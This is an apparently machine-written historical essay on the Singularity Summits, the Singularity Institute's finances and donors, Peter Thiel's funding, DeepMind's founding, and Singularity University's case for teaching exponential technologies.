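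### Stanford, 2006

Hibbard wanted a speaker to argue for regulating AI and had named James Hughes as the obvious choice, but Hughes did not speak until the following year. The Institute had invited other kinds of sceptics.

McKibben appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D projection. According to a live blogger in Fight Aging!'s roundup, he objected to "the immortalitists" and said that people were less happy than they had been fifty years earlier and should aim to live, not to live forever. The blogger thought this shallow and pointed out that one can want both. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tried "to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", as his title put it. The question put to him in the press release was how likely it was that a network of superminds would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades.

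Only one of the fifteen titles, Bostrom's, named a risk from AI, but the press release also listed a question for each of nine speakers, and seven of these concerned in some way whether things would go well for humans. Cory Doctorow's was whether technology would serve people or control them, and Christine Peterson's was how to bring humanity and the biosphere safely through the Singularity. The two exceptions were the questions for Eric Drexler, on nanotechnology, and Sebastian Thrun, on the state of AI. The first Summit was therefore a good deal more concerned with danger than its titles suggest. The later ones may have been too, but the Institute did not publish a comparable set of questions for them.

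One attendee noticed that the largest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", presumably including McKibben. This suggests that many people in the hall had come to hear the idea criticised. Kurzweil predicted that within 15 years medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year.

*Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006), another early account, is more critical of the format. It describes the Summit as part of a formative month for the field but complains that thinkers worked "almost completely without collaboration" and had no shared vocabulary. The criticism is fair, since the programme had already defined the singularity in several ways before the event began.

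### New York, 2009

This was the largest programme, with 31 entries, and the one with the most visible Institute presence, which accounted for six of them. Vassar gave the introduction, Salamon gave two talks, and Yudkowsky gave one, *Cognitive biases and giant risks*. Yudkowsky also sat on a panel with Thiel and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey about changing the world. Goertzel, then the Institute's director of research, spoke on beneficial AI.

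Salamon gave the opening talk, which made the four-step case for working on control of the intelligence explosion. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, called it "a fairly standard 'promise and peril' opening speech". Kurzweil gave two talks, one on exponential growth in information technology and one answering his critics.

The other talks covered a wide range of subjects. Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene spoke on copying brains into computers, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on the mathematical theory of intelligence, de Grey on ageing, Brad Templeton on self-driving cars, and Thiel on macroeconomics. Orban mentions "over 30 speeches and panels in a row" and thought the event a resounding success. Four members of staff made the case for worry, but a great many of the talks did not depend on it.

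### San Francisco, 2012

The last Summit before the sale had the most famous outside speakers. The psychologist Steven Pinker presented his evidence that violence has declined over the centuries. Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, answered questions about the mental shortcuts that lead people into error. Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science, talked about different kinds of mind and wanted Silicon Valley to seek out "quirky, talented kids in Kansas".

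Pinker did not use the word "singularity". In 2008 he had said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Kurzweil spoke straight after him and, according to Mic's reporter, Hamdan Azhar, presented Pinker's figures as further support for his own law of accelerating returns. This was unfair to Pinker, who had credited the fall in violence to civilisation and the Enlightenment. That fall is not evidence for a trend in computing, and we can infer very little from it about a world with machines more intelligent than people. Azhar raised the second problem at the party that evening, when he asked Kurzweil whether the good trends would continue after the singularity. Kurzweil said they would.

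Kurzweil also told the audience that in 25 years medicine would add a year of life for every year that passed. In 2006 he had said 15 years. If both reports are accurate, his predicted date moved from 2021 to 2037 in six years.

Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director the year before, had the job of putting its case. Accounts of *The Singularity, Promise and Peril* give three parts to his argument:

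1. Machines will eventually outdo people. Muehlhauser addressed those who say superhuman AI will always be impossible, and told them that such predictions about what machines can't do would leave them "on the wrong side of history", as 33rd Square's *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI* (2012) reports.
2. The default outcome is bad. He conceded that a general AI was unlikely to favour human goals.
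3. Therefore the work to do is mathematical. "The key to saving the world", in Azhar's report of the talk, is to develop new maths for Friendly AI, and the Institute's goal was to raise the odds of a positive singularity over a negative one.

The first part is the weakest, because plenty of people have been wrong about what machines can do as well as about what they can't. Armstrong (2012), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave examples of both mistakes in *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the same Summit. He opened with the founders of AI, who in 1956 expected to get near human-level intelligence in a few months of work. Nine years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had almost reached its limit. Armstrong thought it safe to say that neither prediction had come true.

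The second part matters more to the Institute's case, because new mathematics is needed only if a good outcome is unlikely without it. Muehlhauser's concession was also unusual that weekend. Vinge, by contrast, told Azhar there was "a good chance it'll be a mellow experience".

Armstrong's talk was about AI danger, though its title did not suggest this. He and Kaj Sotala used the Institute's collection of AI predictions, which went back to the 1950s. Of these predictions, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single middle estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, a process he admitted was somewhat subjective. He also separated the experts' predictions from those of writers and journalists.

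Two typical predictions easily differed by twenty years. The experts were not converging on a date, and their guesses looked much like everybody else's. He then tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. The first is that they predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but the predicted dates did not cluster around the forecasters' life expectancies. The second is that they always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to be worth working on and too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. The predictions fit this theory better, with about a third falling in that range. His own estimate, at 80 per cent confidence, was that AI would arrive in 5 to 100 years.

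Armstrong's explanation was that forecasters confuse predicting how long a known kind of work will take, which past examples make possible, with predicting when someone will find the key idea for an unsolved problem, which can't be done. He thought Moore's law was the first kind of prediction and human-level AI largely the second, so a forecast that goes straight from faster chips to AI leaves out the hard part. He named nobody, but Kurzweil was on the same programme. Kurzweil could have answered that scanning the brain would supply the missing ideas, and Armstrong did say that forecasts for copying a brain were better than most, though even those spread across the whole century.

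He then turned to the dangers of AI. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had claimed that highly intelligent AIs generally behave dangerously, and he weakened this to the claim that many designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. He derived a rule that programmers should be able to convince moderate sceptics that a design is safe, and if they can't, they need to explain why they are going ahead. The weaker claim is much easier to defend than Muehlhauser's, and the rule follows from it without a forecast of when AI will arrive.

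Armstrong also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, another speaker. Armstrong's conclusion was that an opinion held with great confidence is still weak evidence, and he told the audience that this "fits perfectly with Kahneman's point earlier".

### The press

Before the first Summit, Yudkowsky told the San Francisco Chronicle that the outcome could be very good, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong". The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the opening of the article. Its headline, as given in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), included the words "a brave new world with machines more powerful than their creators". Other reporters were slow to cover the event, and on the day most of the coverage came from bloggers.

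The press did report on the danger. Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans* reported from the 2007 Summit that AI researchers wanted ethical guidelines for the technology immediately. Popular Mechanics and the Guardian covered the subject in 2008, and Popular Science did in 2009. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, on the 2010 Summit, asked in its headline whether futurists were leading everyone towards a "nerdocalypse".

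Carl Zimmer, who covered the 2009 Summit for Scientific American, wrote that David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, "was not, in fact, insane". Zimmer returned in 2012 to speak about viruses.

The biggest article, Lev Grossman's *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*, was about Kurzweil and ran on the cover of TIME on 21 February 2011 (Foresight Institute, *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI, and nanotechnology*, 2011). MIRI dates the coverage to 2010, which is probably the year of the Summit, not the magazine. The date and the immortality in the headline both come from Kurzweil. The Singularity Institute could reach millions of readers through this coverage, but they would mostly have read about immortality.

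### What it cost and what it earned

*SIAI—An Examination* is the fullest account of the Institute's finances. Its author, who had no tie to the Institute and had never donated to it, reviewed its annual tax filings (Form 990s) up to 2009. The author eventually decided to donate, so the tone is friendly, but the filings are public and anyone could check the figures.

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, or about $170 per attendee by Bailey's figure of 600. The Institute spread this over several headings in its return, and the author asked for a clearer breakdown in future. The Institute first reported programme income in 2007, all of it from the Summit, which seems to conflict with the statement that the Summits were free and unsponsored until 2008.

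By 2009 the conference was an important source of income for the Institute, which took in $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from the Summit, or 45 cents for every dollar donated. The Summit figure is income before costs, so it doesn't show how much profit the Summit made. With 800 people attending, it comes to about $243 each, under half the $498 ticket price, and some of it was presumably sponsorship, so many attendees must have paid a reduced price or nothing. In the same year the Institute reported a theft of $118,803, equal to more than half of the conference income.

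The author reports that the Summit made a surplus in 2010 and calls this "a significant achievement". A surplus is plausible because income had been keeping pace with costs. But the author gives no amount and did not yet have the 2010 return when writing, so the claim probably rests on what people at the Institute said. The returns don't show how much of the staff's attention the conference took, which may have mattered more than the money for an organisation this small.

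### Whether the broad programme helped

The Institute wanted the Summit to serve what it called movement-building, which meant recruiting supporters and researchers through events and websites. A 2010 post on We Blog the World, by someone who had helped to market the first Summit, describes it as a venue for leading thinkers, "whether they be scientist, enthusiast, or skeptic". The organisers' 2006 notice, quoted by IEET, gives equal space to people who want to hasten the singularity and people who think it dangerous or unlikely. By these accounts the event was not meant to persuade anyone of the Institute's own view, so a talk by Pinker or Grandin did not distract from its purpose.

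*SIAI—An Examination* goes further, arguing that the conference directly served the aim of reducing existential risk by raising awareness, building a network and attracting funds, and that these benefits were effectively free if it paid for itself. The paper draws on Yudkowsky's scale of future shock, according to which people are enthusiastic about ideas one level beyond what they are used to and frightened by ideas three levels beyond. Familiar subjects and favourable articles would therefore make the stranger subjects respectable, and experts who were afraid of looking foolish would be more willing to work on them.

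The invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit spurred the philosopher David Chalmers to think carefully about the singularity, and he published a long paper on it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the following year. The paper discussed whether an intelligence explosion would happen, a question the Institute wanted serious philosophers to write about. Chalmers might not have accepted an invitation to a conference on Friendly AI alone. His case is good evidence that the Summits could draw academics to the subject, but it doesn't show how often they did, and nobody seems to have tracked what other speakers or attendees did next.

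Fight Aging! liked the Summit for nearly the opposite reason. Its author thought that campaigners should loudly take the most extreme position the facts allow, so that the middle ground of debate moves towards them. This reasoning supports holding a conference but counts against filling it with respectable talks about genomics.

Because of this breadth, outsiders could not tell what the Institute thought. The clearest example came before the first Summit, in the comments on Fight Aging!'s announcement. Kip Werking said that the Institute's members seemed far too confident that the singularity would be good. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the Institute, was baffled and replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then quoted the Institute's own website, which gave its mission as accelerating the singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson explained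 that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the Institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and would build it only if the research showed that it was.

Werking had read the website correctly, because it still described what Yudkowsky had believed in about 2000. The Institute had completely changed its mind since then but had not yet fully said so. It therefore took a risk by presenting its message beside Kurzweil's every year, because anyone who already associated the word "singularity" with Kurzweil would assume that the Institute agreed with him.

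By 2012 Azhar found "a striking aura of exuberance" among the attendees, who were certain that the future would be radically different and better. The Institute's message seems to have been diluted. Azhar's headline was about immortality, but his article has a passage on the Institute under the subheading "Friendly AI is the key to saving the world", so one talk among seventeen was enough to convey the message to an attentive newcomer.

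## Shared funders, officers and audiences

Shared funders, staff or followers are a stronger tie between two organisations than a shared stage. The Singularity Institute and SU were linked most closely by the people who worked for both. Peter Thiel also appears to have given to both, though the evidence that he gave to SU is thin. Most of the larger donors who answered a survey about their 2013 gifts had first found the Institute through Yudkowsky's writing.

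### Thiel's gifts to the Institute

Thiel was funding the Institute before it held its first Summit. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he joined the Institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before his matching challenge closed and three months before the Summit.

*SIAI—An Examination* lists three large gifts from the Institute's tax filings for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together they made up most of the public donations that year. The author had expected the Institute to rely on small donations from futurism enthusiasts and admitted to having been "out to lunch". Forbes reported in 2009 that Thiel had given the Institute more than $100,000, which was correct but low, since he had given $125,000 in 2007 alone.

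The later figures come from MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the Thiel Foundation's tax filing for 2014, *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), and MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists contributors' lifetime totals.

| Period | Thiel's recorded gifts |
|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000 |
| 2007 | $125,000 |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | $250,000 |
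| Calendar year 2014 | $250,000, possibly the same gift |
| Lifetime total, as of April 2026 | $1,627,000 |

MIRI started its fundraising year in March because gifts from its winter drive kept arriving until February. A payment in January or February 2014 would therefore appear in MIRI's figure for "2013" and in the foundation's filing for 2014.

The dated gifts add up to at most $725,000, so at least $900,000 of the lifetime total was given in other years, unless MIRI counted matching funds that Thiel's gifts attracted. Most of that $900,000 probably came between 2008 and 2012, because the foundation's charitable spending rose from $2.3 million in 2009 to $11 million in 2012, and Thiel says he had lost enthusiasm for the Institute by 2015. If those dates are right, he gave most heavily while the Institute was still running the Summit.

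By 2014, at least, MIRI was not the main cause that Thiel's foundation supported. It received about 3 per cent of the foundation's $8 million in grants that year, while two organisations that work on ageing, the SENS Foundation and the Methuselah Foundation, received $700,000 between them. The foundation's 2014 filing also lists $29,167 for Vitalik Buterin, a young programmer, under a fellowship scheme for people under twenty. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has since given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times what Thiel's foundation gave.

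### The other large donors

By then the Institute relied on Thiel much less. Over the winter of 2010 to 2011 two other donors, Edwin Evans and the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. In the year from March 2013, MIRI raised about $1.66 million:

- $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, in the currency XRP
- $250,000 from Thiel
- $100,000 from Tallinn
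- $690,000 from other individuals and their employers' matching schemes
- about $94,000 in donated goods and services and small affiliate schemes

Thiel gave 15 per cent of the total. The three named donors still gave more than half, so the Institute still depended on a few rich people, though mostly different ones. Tallinn has now given about $4,000 more in total than the Thiel Foundation.

MIRI reported that its funding grew by about 75 per cent in the first year after the sale of the Summit. Nearly three-quarters of the increase came from McCaleb's gift, so the sale does not explain most of the growth. Without the gift, funding would have grown by about 20 per cent.

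### Money for Singularity University

Thiel may also have helped fund SU, but the only evidence is one sentence in a May 2014 report by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation. The Center reported that he had contributed to the university through his private foundation, but gave no amount or date. The foundation's filing for 2014 lists no grant to SU, which had become a for-profit company by then. If the report is right, the gift probably dates from SU's years as a nonprofit. It may have been small, and nothing suggests that SU depended on it, since Google and other companies also backed the university.

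In its launch release, published by SpaceRef as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus*, SU thanked a group of "Associate Founders" for "philanthropic capital, time and key relationships". Diamandis later named twelve Associate Founders, and Thiel was not among them.

One smaller donor seems to have supported both organisations. Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity University* (2009) lists a Chris Haley in SU's Founder's Circle, and MIRI credits a donor of the same name with $60,450. They are very likely the same man. There may have been other shared donors who don't appear in MIRI's list, which includes only those who wish to be recognised. Zahra, for instance, is missing from it despite his $123,000.

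### Thiel's second thoughts

Around the start of 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union, a student debating society, why he had lost interest in the Institute. A blog post, *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), has a rough transcript. He remembered the Institute as an "accelerationist utopian" project that wanted faster progress with a little care. When he got back in touch in 2015, people there no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He thought the project had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp", after the desert festival, and had moved "from transhumanism to Luddite". To support this, he read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky declared that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, a newer name for the problem of Friendly AI.

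This is good evidence of why Thiel left but much weaker evidence of what the Institute believed when he arrived. By 2003, more than two years before Thiel's first large gift, Yudkowsky had stopped wanting a superintelligence whatever the consequences. Thiel may have relied on the same outdated mission statement that misled Kip Werking in 2006.

A kinder reading of Thiel's complaint is that he objected to the change of plan. In 2005 the Institute still planned to build a safe AI itself, so a donor could accept everything it taught about danger and still expect it to move fast. This reading better fits his remark that people already thought AI "kind of dangerous" around 2003, and in need of hard work to make it friendly. But the remark also means that the flip from utopian to Luddite was less complete than he made it sound.

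Thiel disagreed with Kurzweil too. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Conversations with Tyler), he called *The Singularity Is Near* "hyperoptimistic". He objected mainly to a future in which people need only "sit back, eat popcorn, and watch", because he believed that progress depends on what people choose to do. Someone with that view could fund the Institute because it was trying to do something, and would lose patience once its people wanted others to do less.

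Thiel's support lasted from December 2005 until at least early 2014. MIRI now lists his foundation among its past contributors, meaning it gave less than $500 in the five years before April 2026. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a LessWrong post, says that in 2013 he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit, a meeting about how to do the most good with one's money and time. It also suggests that he has had little to do with these circles for about a decade.

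### People with a role on both sides

The overlap in people is easier to document.

| Person | At the Institute or the Summit | At SU |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Adviser from 2004, regular Summit speaker | Co-founder |
| Peter Diamandis | Summit speaker, 2008 | Co-founder |
| Ben Goertzel | Director of research from 2007 | Faculty and advisers |
| Barney Pell | Summit speaker, 2007 | Associate founder |
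| Neil Jacobstein | Summit speaker, 2007 | Faculty and advisers |
| Aubrey de Grey | Summit speaker, 2009 | Faculty and advisers |
| Sonia Arrison | Her website covered the 2008 Summit | Associate founder |
| Bruce Klein | Announced the 2008 Summit | Worked on the first summer programme |

Most of these ties are slight. Speaking at a conference does not make someone part of the organisation that runs it, and Arrison's only documented link to the Institute is an article. Kurzweil and Goertzel had stronger ties because both held formal positions.

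Biographical notes usually list Kurzweil as a director of the Institute from 2007 to 2010 as well as an adviser. If they are right, he was on its board when he founded SU. But his partnership with Diamandis owed little to the Institute. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis calls him a "fellow X PRIZE Trustee", so the two also worked together at Diamandis's own foundation.

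Goertzel is the clearest example of this overlap. He became the Institute's director of research in September 2007, and by February 2009 SU counted him among its faculty and advisers. SU's faculty list that summer gave both his company, Novamente, and his post at the Institute. He thus held the Institute's most senior research title while publicly associated with SU, and neither organization seems to have found this awkward. This was possible partly because Goertzel was more hopeful about AI than Yudkowsky. He was building a general AI, OpenCog, with support from the Institute and Novamente, though Yudkowsky by then thought such work premature. OpenCog was central to Goertzel's work at the Institute until 2010, so the Institute's own staff were also divided between hope and worry.

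The Lifeboat Foundation is a nonprofit that aims to help humanity survive existential risks. In February 2009 it announced SU's launch with delight and named nine of its own people among SU's faculty and advisers, including Kurzweil, Goertzel, de Grey and Jacobstein. This group, at least, did not see worry about extinction as a reason to avoid SU.

David Orban was another of the nine. He is probably the Orban who called the 2009 Summit a resounding success, in which case the praise came from someone affiliated with SU.

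The Summit also gave Diamandis's circle an audience before SU existed. *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), an attendee's blog post, records that the X Prize Foundation announced there that it planned to enter education. The foundation wanted to offer a prize and asked the audience how best to frame the problem. The prize was not an early version of SU, which was a school, but Diamandis's foundation was already seeking ideas about education from the Summit's audience a year before SU's founding meeting.

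### Bruce Klein and Susan Fonseca-Klein

At first glance, the Kleins appear to have left the Institute's staff for SU. In *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, posted to the SL4 mailing list on 29 August 2008, Klein (2008) invited his "fellow Singularitarians" to sign up for that October's conference. Three weeks later he and Fonseca-Klein attended SU's founding meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. She was SU's chief of staff by February 2009, and that August Diamandis singled out both of them for thanks.

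Klein sent the invitation from an address at Novamente, Goertzel's company. He was helping to promote the Summit, but he may have done so as a volunteer, a contractor or an officer of the Institute. Fonseca-Klein has a documented role only at SU. The evidence shows that one of the Summit's promoters went on to help launch SU, but not that two of the Institute's employees left for SU. In 2008 a person could work on both the Summit and SU in the same month, so joining SU did not require leaving the Summit.

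### Where the Institute's donors came from

MIRI asked nearly every donor who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came into contact with it, and about 35 replied. Twenty-one found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Four came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010.

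So Yudkowsky's writing accounts for about 25 of the 35, or seven in ten. Even if the Summit had introduced everyone else, its share would have been less than three in ten, and the true share was presumably lower, because people also hear of organisations from friends, books and search engines. This is a poor result for a conference that had run for seven years and drawn crowds of several hundred.

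The survey is weaker evidence than these fractions suggest because it asked about first contact, and a conference may do more to turn readers into donors than to find new readers. Someone who had read LessWrong for two years, then met the staff at a Summit and donated the following week, would count as a LessWrong donor.

MIRI surveyed its donors after it had sold the conference and turned to mathematics. About half of the respondents mentioned their excitement about the new technical research. Donors who had preferred the Summit to the research had less reason to give in 2013, and the survey missed any who stopped. MIRI also lost some donors who cared mainly about rationality training. They had moved, as planned, to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that had developed within the Institute. These donors had probably come from LessWrong.

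Counting donors doesn't show how much they gave. One gift from McCaleb was worth 175 gifts of $3,000, so a conference that found one donor like him in seven years would have been worthwhile. The Summits can't be credited with finding Thiel, because he was already giving before the first one.

Even so, two other remarks by MIRI are consistent with the survey. MIRI had found it "very difficult" to attract donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas about existential risk, AI risk, effective altruism or rationality. Hundreds of blog posts could give people that long exposure in a way that a weekend of talks on genomics and quiz-playing computers could not. MIRI also thought that some supporters had bought Summit tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because they had bought one, so the Institute would have received some of the Summit's income anyway.

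MIRI concluded that it should send new contacts towards those communities first and ask the contacts for money later, the opposite of the Summit's broad appeal.

### DeepMind

The best-known result of the shared venue came from a meeting between an investor and two speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010, and that autumn they formally set up DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. Few investors at the time would consider a firm that planned years of research and had no product.

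Thiel was an obvious exception, and the Summit let him meet people like them. He had been giving parties for it for years. Reason's *Technology Is at the Center* describes the one that opened the 2007 Summit, with perhaps 100 guests at his San Francisco townhouse. According to most later accounts, Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to Thiel at a similar gathering in 2010. Hassabis has said in interviews that he expected everyone there to be pitching ideas, so he talked to Thiel about how well chess balances the bishop against the knight. Thiel, a strong player, was interested and invited them back to explain the company. He became one of its first large investors, and Tallinn invested too.

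The Summit therefore mattered more for its guest list than for its programme. Legg already knew the Institute's ideas, since he was arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments on his essays in 2008. Thiel might have funded DeepMind without the Summit if somebody else had introduced him to Hassabis and Legg, but they had no other obvious route to him.

The Institute must have had reservations about this outcome. Legg took the danger from AI seriously, and from the Institute's point of view it was better for him to run such a company than someone who did not. But in 2008 he had doubted that a cautious group would build advanced AI first, and DeepMind did not wait. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. MIRI had just raised $1.66 million in its best fundraising year so far, and had three full-time researchers working on Friendly AI.

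## Singularity University and the teaching of exponential technologies

The Institute relied on donations from a few rich supporters, while SU got its money from companies and the people it taught. SU taught them about "exponential technologies" and how to use them on "grand challenges". Exponential technologies are fields such as computing, biotechnology and AI, which SU says improve by about the same percentage every year and so double at regular intervals. Grand challenges are large human problems, such as disease, poverty and the supply of clean energy. SU's entry on the World Economic Forum's website describes its mission as teaching leaders "to apply exponential technologies to address humanity's grand challenges".

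### The argument for the school

Kurzweil put the case in the launch release that SpaceRef published in February 2009. Health, nanotechnology and AI had reached the steep part of an exponential curve, he said, and "only these accelerating technologies" had the scale to deal with energy, the environment, disease and poverty. With the steps that he and Diamandis mostly took for granted, the argument runs like this:

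1. Computing and the fields that depend on it improve exponentially and will go on doing so.
2. The grand challenges are so large that only something growing at that rate can catch up with them.
3. Most leaders don't see this coming, because they know one field and expect change at the pace they are used to.
4. So a school that teaches leaders several of these fields at once will help to solve the challenges.

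Many technologies improve exponentially, but exponential growth can be fast or slow. World economic output also grows exponentially, at 1.6 per cent a year by the figure Norvig used when he argued with Kurzweil in 2007. An exponential curve has no point where the growth rate jumps. Something that grows by 40 per cent a year does so every year, and the bend people see in a chart depends on the scale of the axis.

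The investment newsletter Rational Optimist Society, in *Has the singularity begun?*, made SU's case again in 2026 with newer figures. It is a weak source, since it exists to recommend investments, but its start and end prices are enough to work out the yearly rates. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies bill.)

| What changed | Reported change | Average change per year | Time to halve or double |
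|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level of AI ability | $37.50 to $0.14 per million tokens in three years | −84% | 4.5 months |
| Solar modules | $2 to $0.10 per watt since 2010 | −17% | 3.7 years |
| Battery storage | Down 99% in 30 years | −14% | 4.5 years |
| World economic output (Norvig's figure) | Steady growth over a century | +1.6% | 44 years |

The price of AI halves about ten times as fast as the price of solar modules. A manager taught only that both are exponential learns very little about when either will matter to the business. Two end points also can't show that the path between them was exponential, since an exponential curve fits any two prices.

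Nevertheless, the first premise now looks strongest in AI. According to the newsletter, the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. The newsletter is wrong to add that models complete these tasks "reliably", because the usual measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

Singularity University's *About Singularity* now makes a much bolder claim, that the next hundred years will hold 20,000 years of technological change. The number comes from Kurzweil, who assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade and measured progress in years at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half as much.

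SU explains Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress as going from the birth of agriculture to the birth of the internet, twice. This is a mistake, because Kurzweil counts years at the rate of progress in 2000. If that rate had always doubled every decade, all progress before 2000 would add up to at most 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 20 such years. Kurzweil's claim is therefore hundreds of times more extreme than SU makes it sound to its customers. It is also untestable, because nobody has a unit for a year of progress.

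The second premise is the weakest. Kurzweil's "only" is false, since health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s with an old vaccine, a forked needle and a lot of organisation. Whether a falling price solves a large problem depends on how much of the problem is due to that price. Suppose a treatment costs $100 per patient, of which $30 pays for a genetic test and $70 for nurses, drugs and transport. If the test halves in price every four years, then after twelve years it costs $3.75 and the treatment costs $73.75. Even if the test were free, the treatment would cost $70, and in poor countries the main difficulty is usually paying for the nurses, drugs and transport.

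SU's answer was to combine technologies. Salim Ismail, its first executive director, said in the launch release that the best openings for innovation might come from places "where the technologies converge". On this view, a second technology can remove an obstacle that the first leaves in place. For example, Matternet, a company that a group at SU started in 2011, planned to send goods by drone to places without usable roads. This is a decent reply and the best reason for teaching so many fields together, but it assumes that some technology exists for each obstacle. A drone can deliver goods where there is no road, but it cannot do a nurse's work.

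In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the age of abundance Diamandis expects from AI has not arrived. That is true, but it counts only against people who claim it is already here. SU is predicting where the curves lead, so a critic has to show that they will flatten or that the other $70 will stay.

The third premise, that leaders lack this knowledge and would act on it if they had it, is plausible but hard to test. SU reports that it has more than 15,000 alumni and that 92 per cent of them recommend it. Satisfied alumni may have learned something useful, but neither figure shows that they solved problems they would otherwise have left alone. Testing that would require comparing alumni with similar applicants who didn't get in.

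SU's argument also depends on the unstated premise that leaders who master these technologies will do more good than harm with them. Nikola Danaylov, who writes and interviews futurists on his Singularity Weblog, attacked SU's slogan "Be Exponential" on this ground. He wrote that people can be disruptive, innovative and exponential and "still cause the extinction of all life on our planet". He thought SU had confused being exponential, which was only a means, with the noble end of solving grand challenges.

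### A confidential meeting and a public launch

SU's founders met on Saturday 20 September 2008 in a conference room at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Nicholas Carr, a sceptical writer on technology, got hold of a group photograph and described the day on his blog, Rough Type. An audience of a few dozen heard speakers including Diamandis, Kurzweil, Google co-founder Larry Page, Ames director Pete Worden, a researcher from IBM and a director from Cisco. Diamandis told them that SU would gather leaders who would "understand and facilitate the development" of exponentially advancing technologies and "apply, focus and guide" them for the benefit of humanity and its environment.

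The organisers asked everyone to keep the meeting confidential until they announced SU publicly. Dharmendra Modha of IBM posted a cheerful note about it the next day, but the note soon disappeared from his website. People involved in the launch politely asked another blogger to take down a post. Carr joked that they didn't want to frighten the humans. More likely, SU was saving its news for a better occasion.

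Kurzweil announced Singularity University at the TED conference in Long Beach, California, on 3 February 2009. Scientific American reported that he would be chancellor. Google became the first "Corporate Founder" and, according to Digital Trends, gave $1 million. Other companies followed, including the software company Autodesk and the phone maker Nokia.

The launch releases from SU and NASA both named Worden as a founder. NASA (2009) later added a clarification to its release, explaining that Worden had hosted the September meeting and that he and some colleagues had advised the founders. NASA also said that none of its employees helped to run SU or had a financial interest in it, though staff could lecture there or attend as students. The only reason NASA gave for the clarification was to avoid confusion. A more pressing reason may have been that NASA was SU's landlord. A director who had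 founded an organisation and then leased it government property would have had a conflict of interest. SU still says on its website that it launched with NASA's support, which in practice consisted of a room for the first meeting, some advice and a lease.

### The summer course and the executive programmes

The first summer course lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. Digital Trends put the class at 30 students and Scientific American at about 40, the usual figure. Both reported that SU planned to expand to 120, which it hoped to do the following summer, according to Scientific American. Scientific American also wrote that the founders wanted world leaders and chief executives to attend. This seems to confuse the summer course, which was for graduate students, with the separate three- and ten-day programmes that SU sold to executives.

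For the first three weeks the students covered all ten of SU's fields:

- forecasting and the study of the future
- computers and the networks that join them
- biotechnology, including the analysis of biological data by computer
- nanotechnology
- medicine, brain science and ways of enhancing people
- AI and robotics
- energy and the environment
- space and the physical sciences
- law, policy and ethics
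- starting and financing companies

In the next three weeks each student studied one field further, and in the last three they worked on a project and then received a certificate. SU's release described its subjects as disciplines "whose developments are exponentially accelerating", a description that does not fit law and ethics well. The first three weeks covered ten fields, which left about two days for each. That was enough time to learn what people in a field were excited about, but hardly enough to judge whether they were right.

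SU had few permanent staff. Fortune's *When the professor works at Google* (2013) counted 160 guest lecturers a year, of whom 40 per cent changed each year. In some tracks SU replaced up to 85 per cent of the curriculum annually. Page, the geneticist Craig Venter and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf all lectured. This kept the material current and let students hear from people doing the work. But changing a course so quickly leaves little time to find out which earlier forecasts were wrong, and the lecturers who made them may not return.

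Visitors were often impressed. Wadhwa (2010) complained in *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All* that most of the Valley's entrepreneurs thought too small, but a few hours at SU left him "blown away", and he later joined its faculty. In *What it's like to be a student at Singularity University* (2013), an AI researcher explains why he enrolled. Kurzweil's books had led him into computer science, and a friend from SU's first class had said that it changed his outlook on life. He already taught AI at a university, so he probably did not need two days on the basics.

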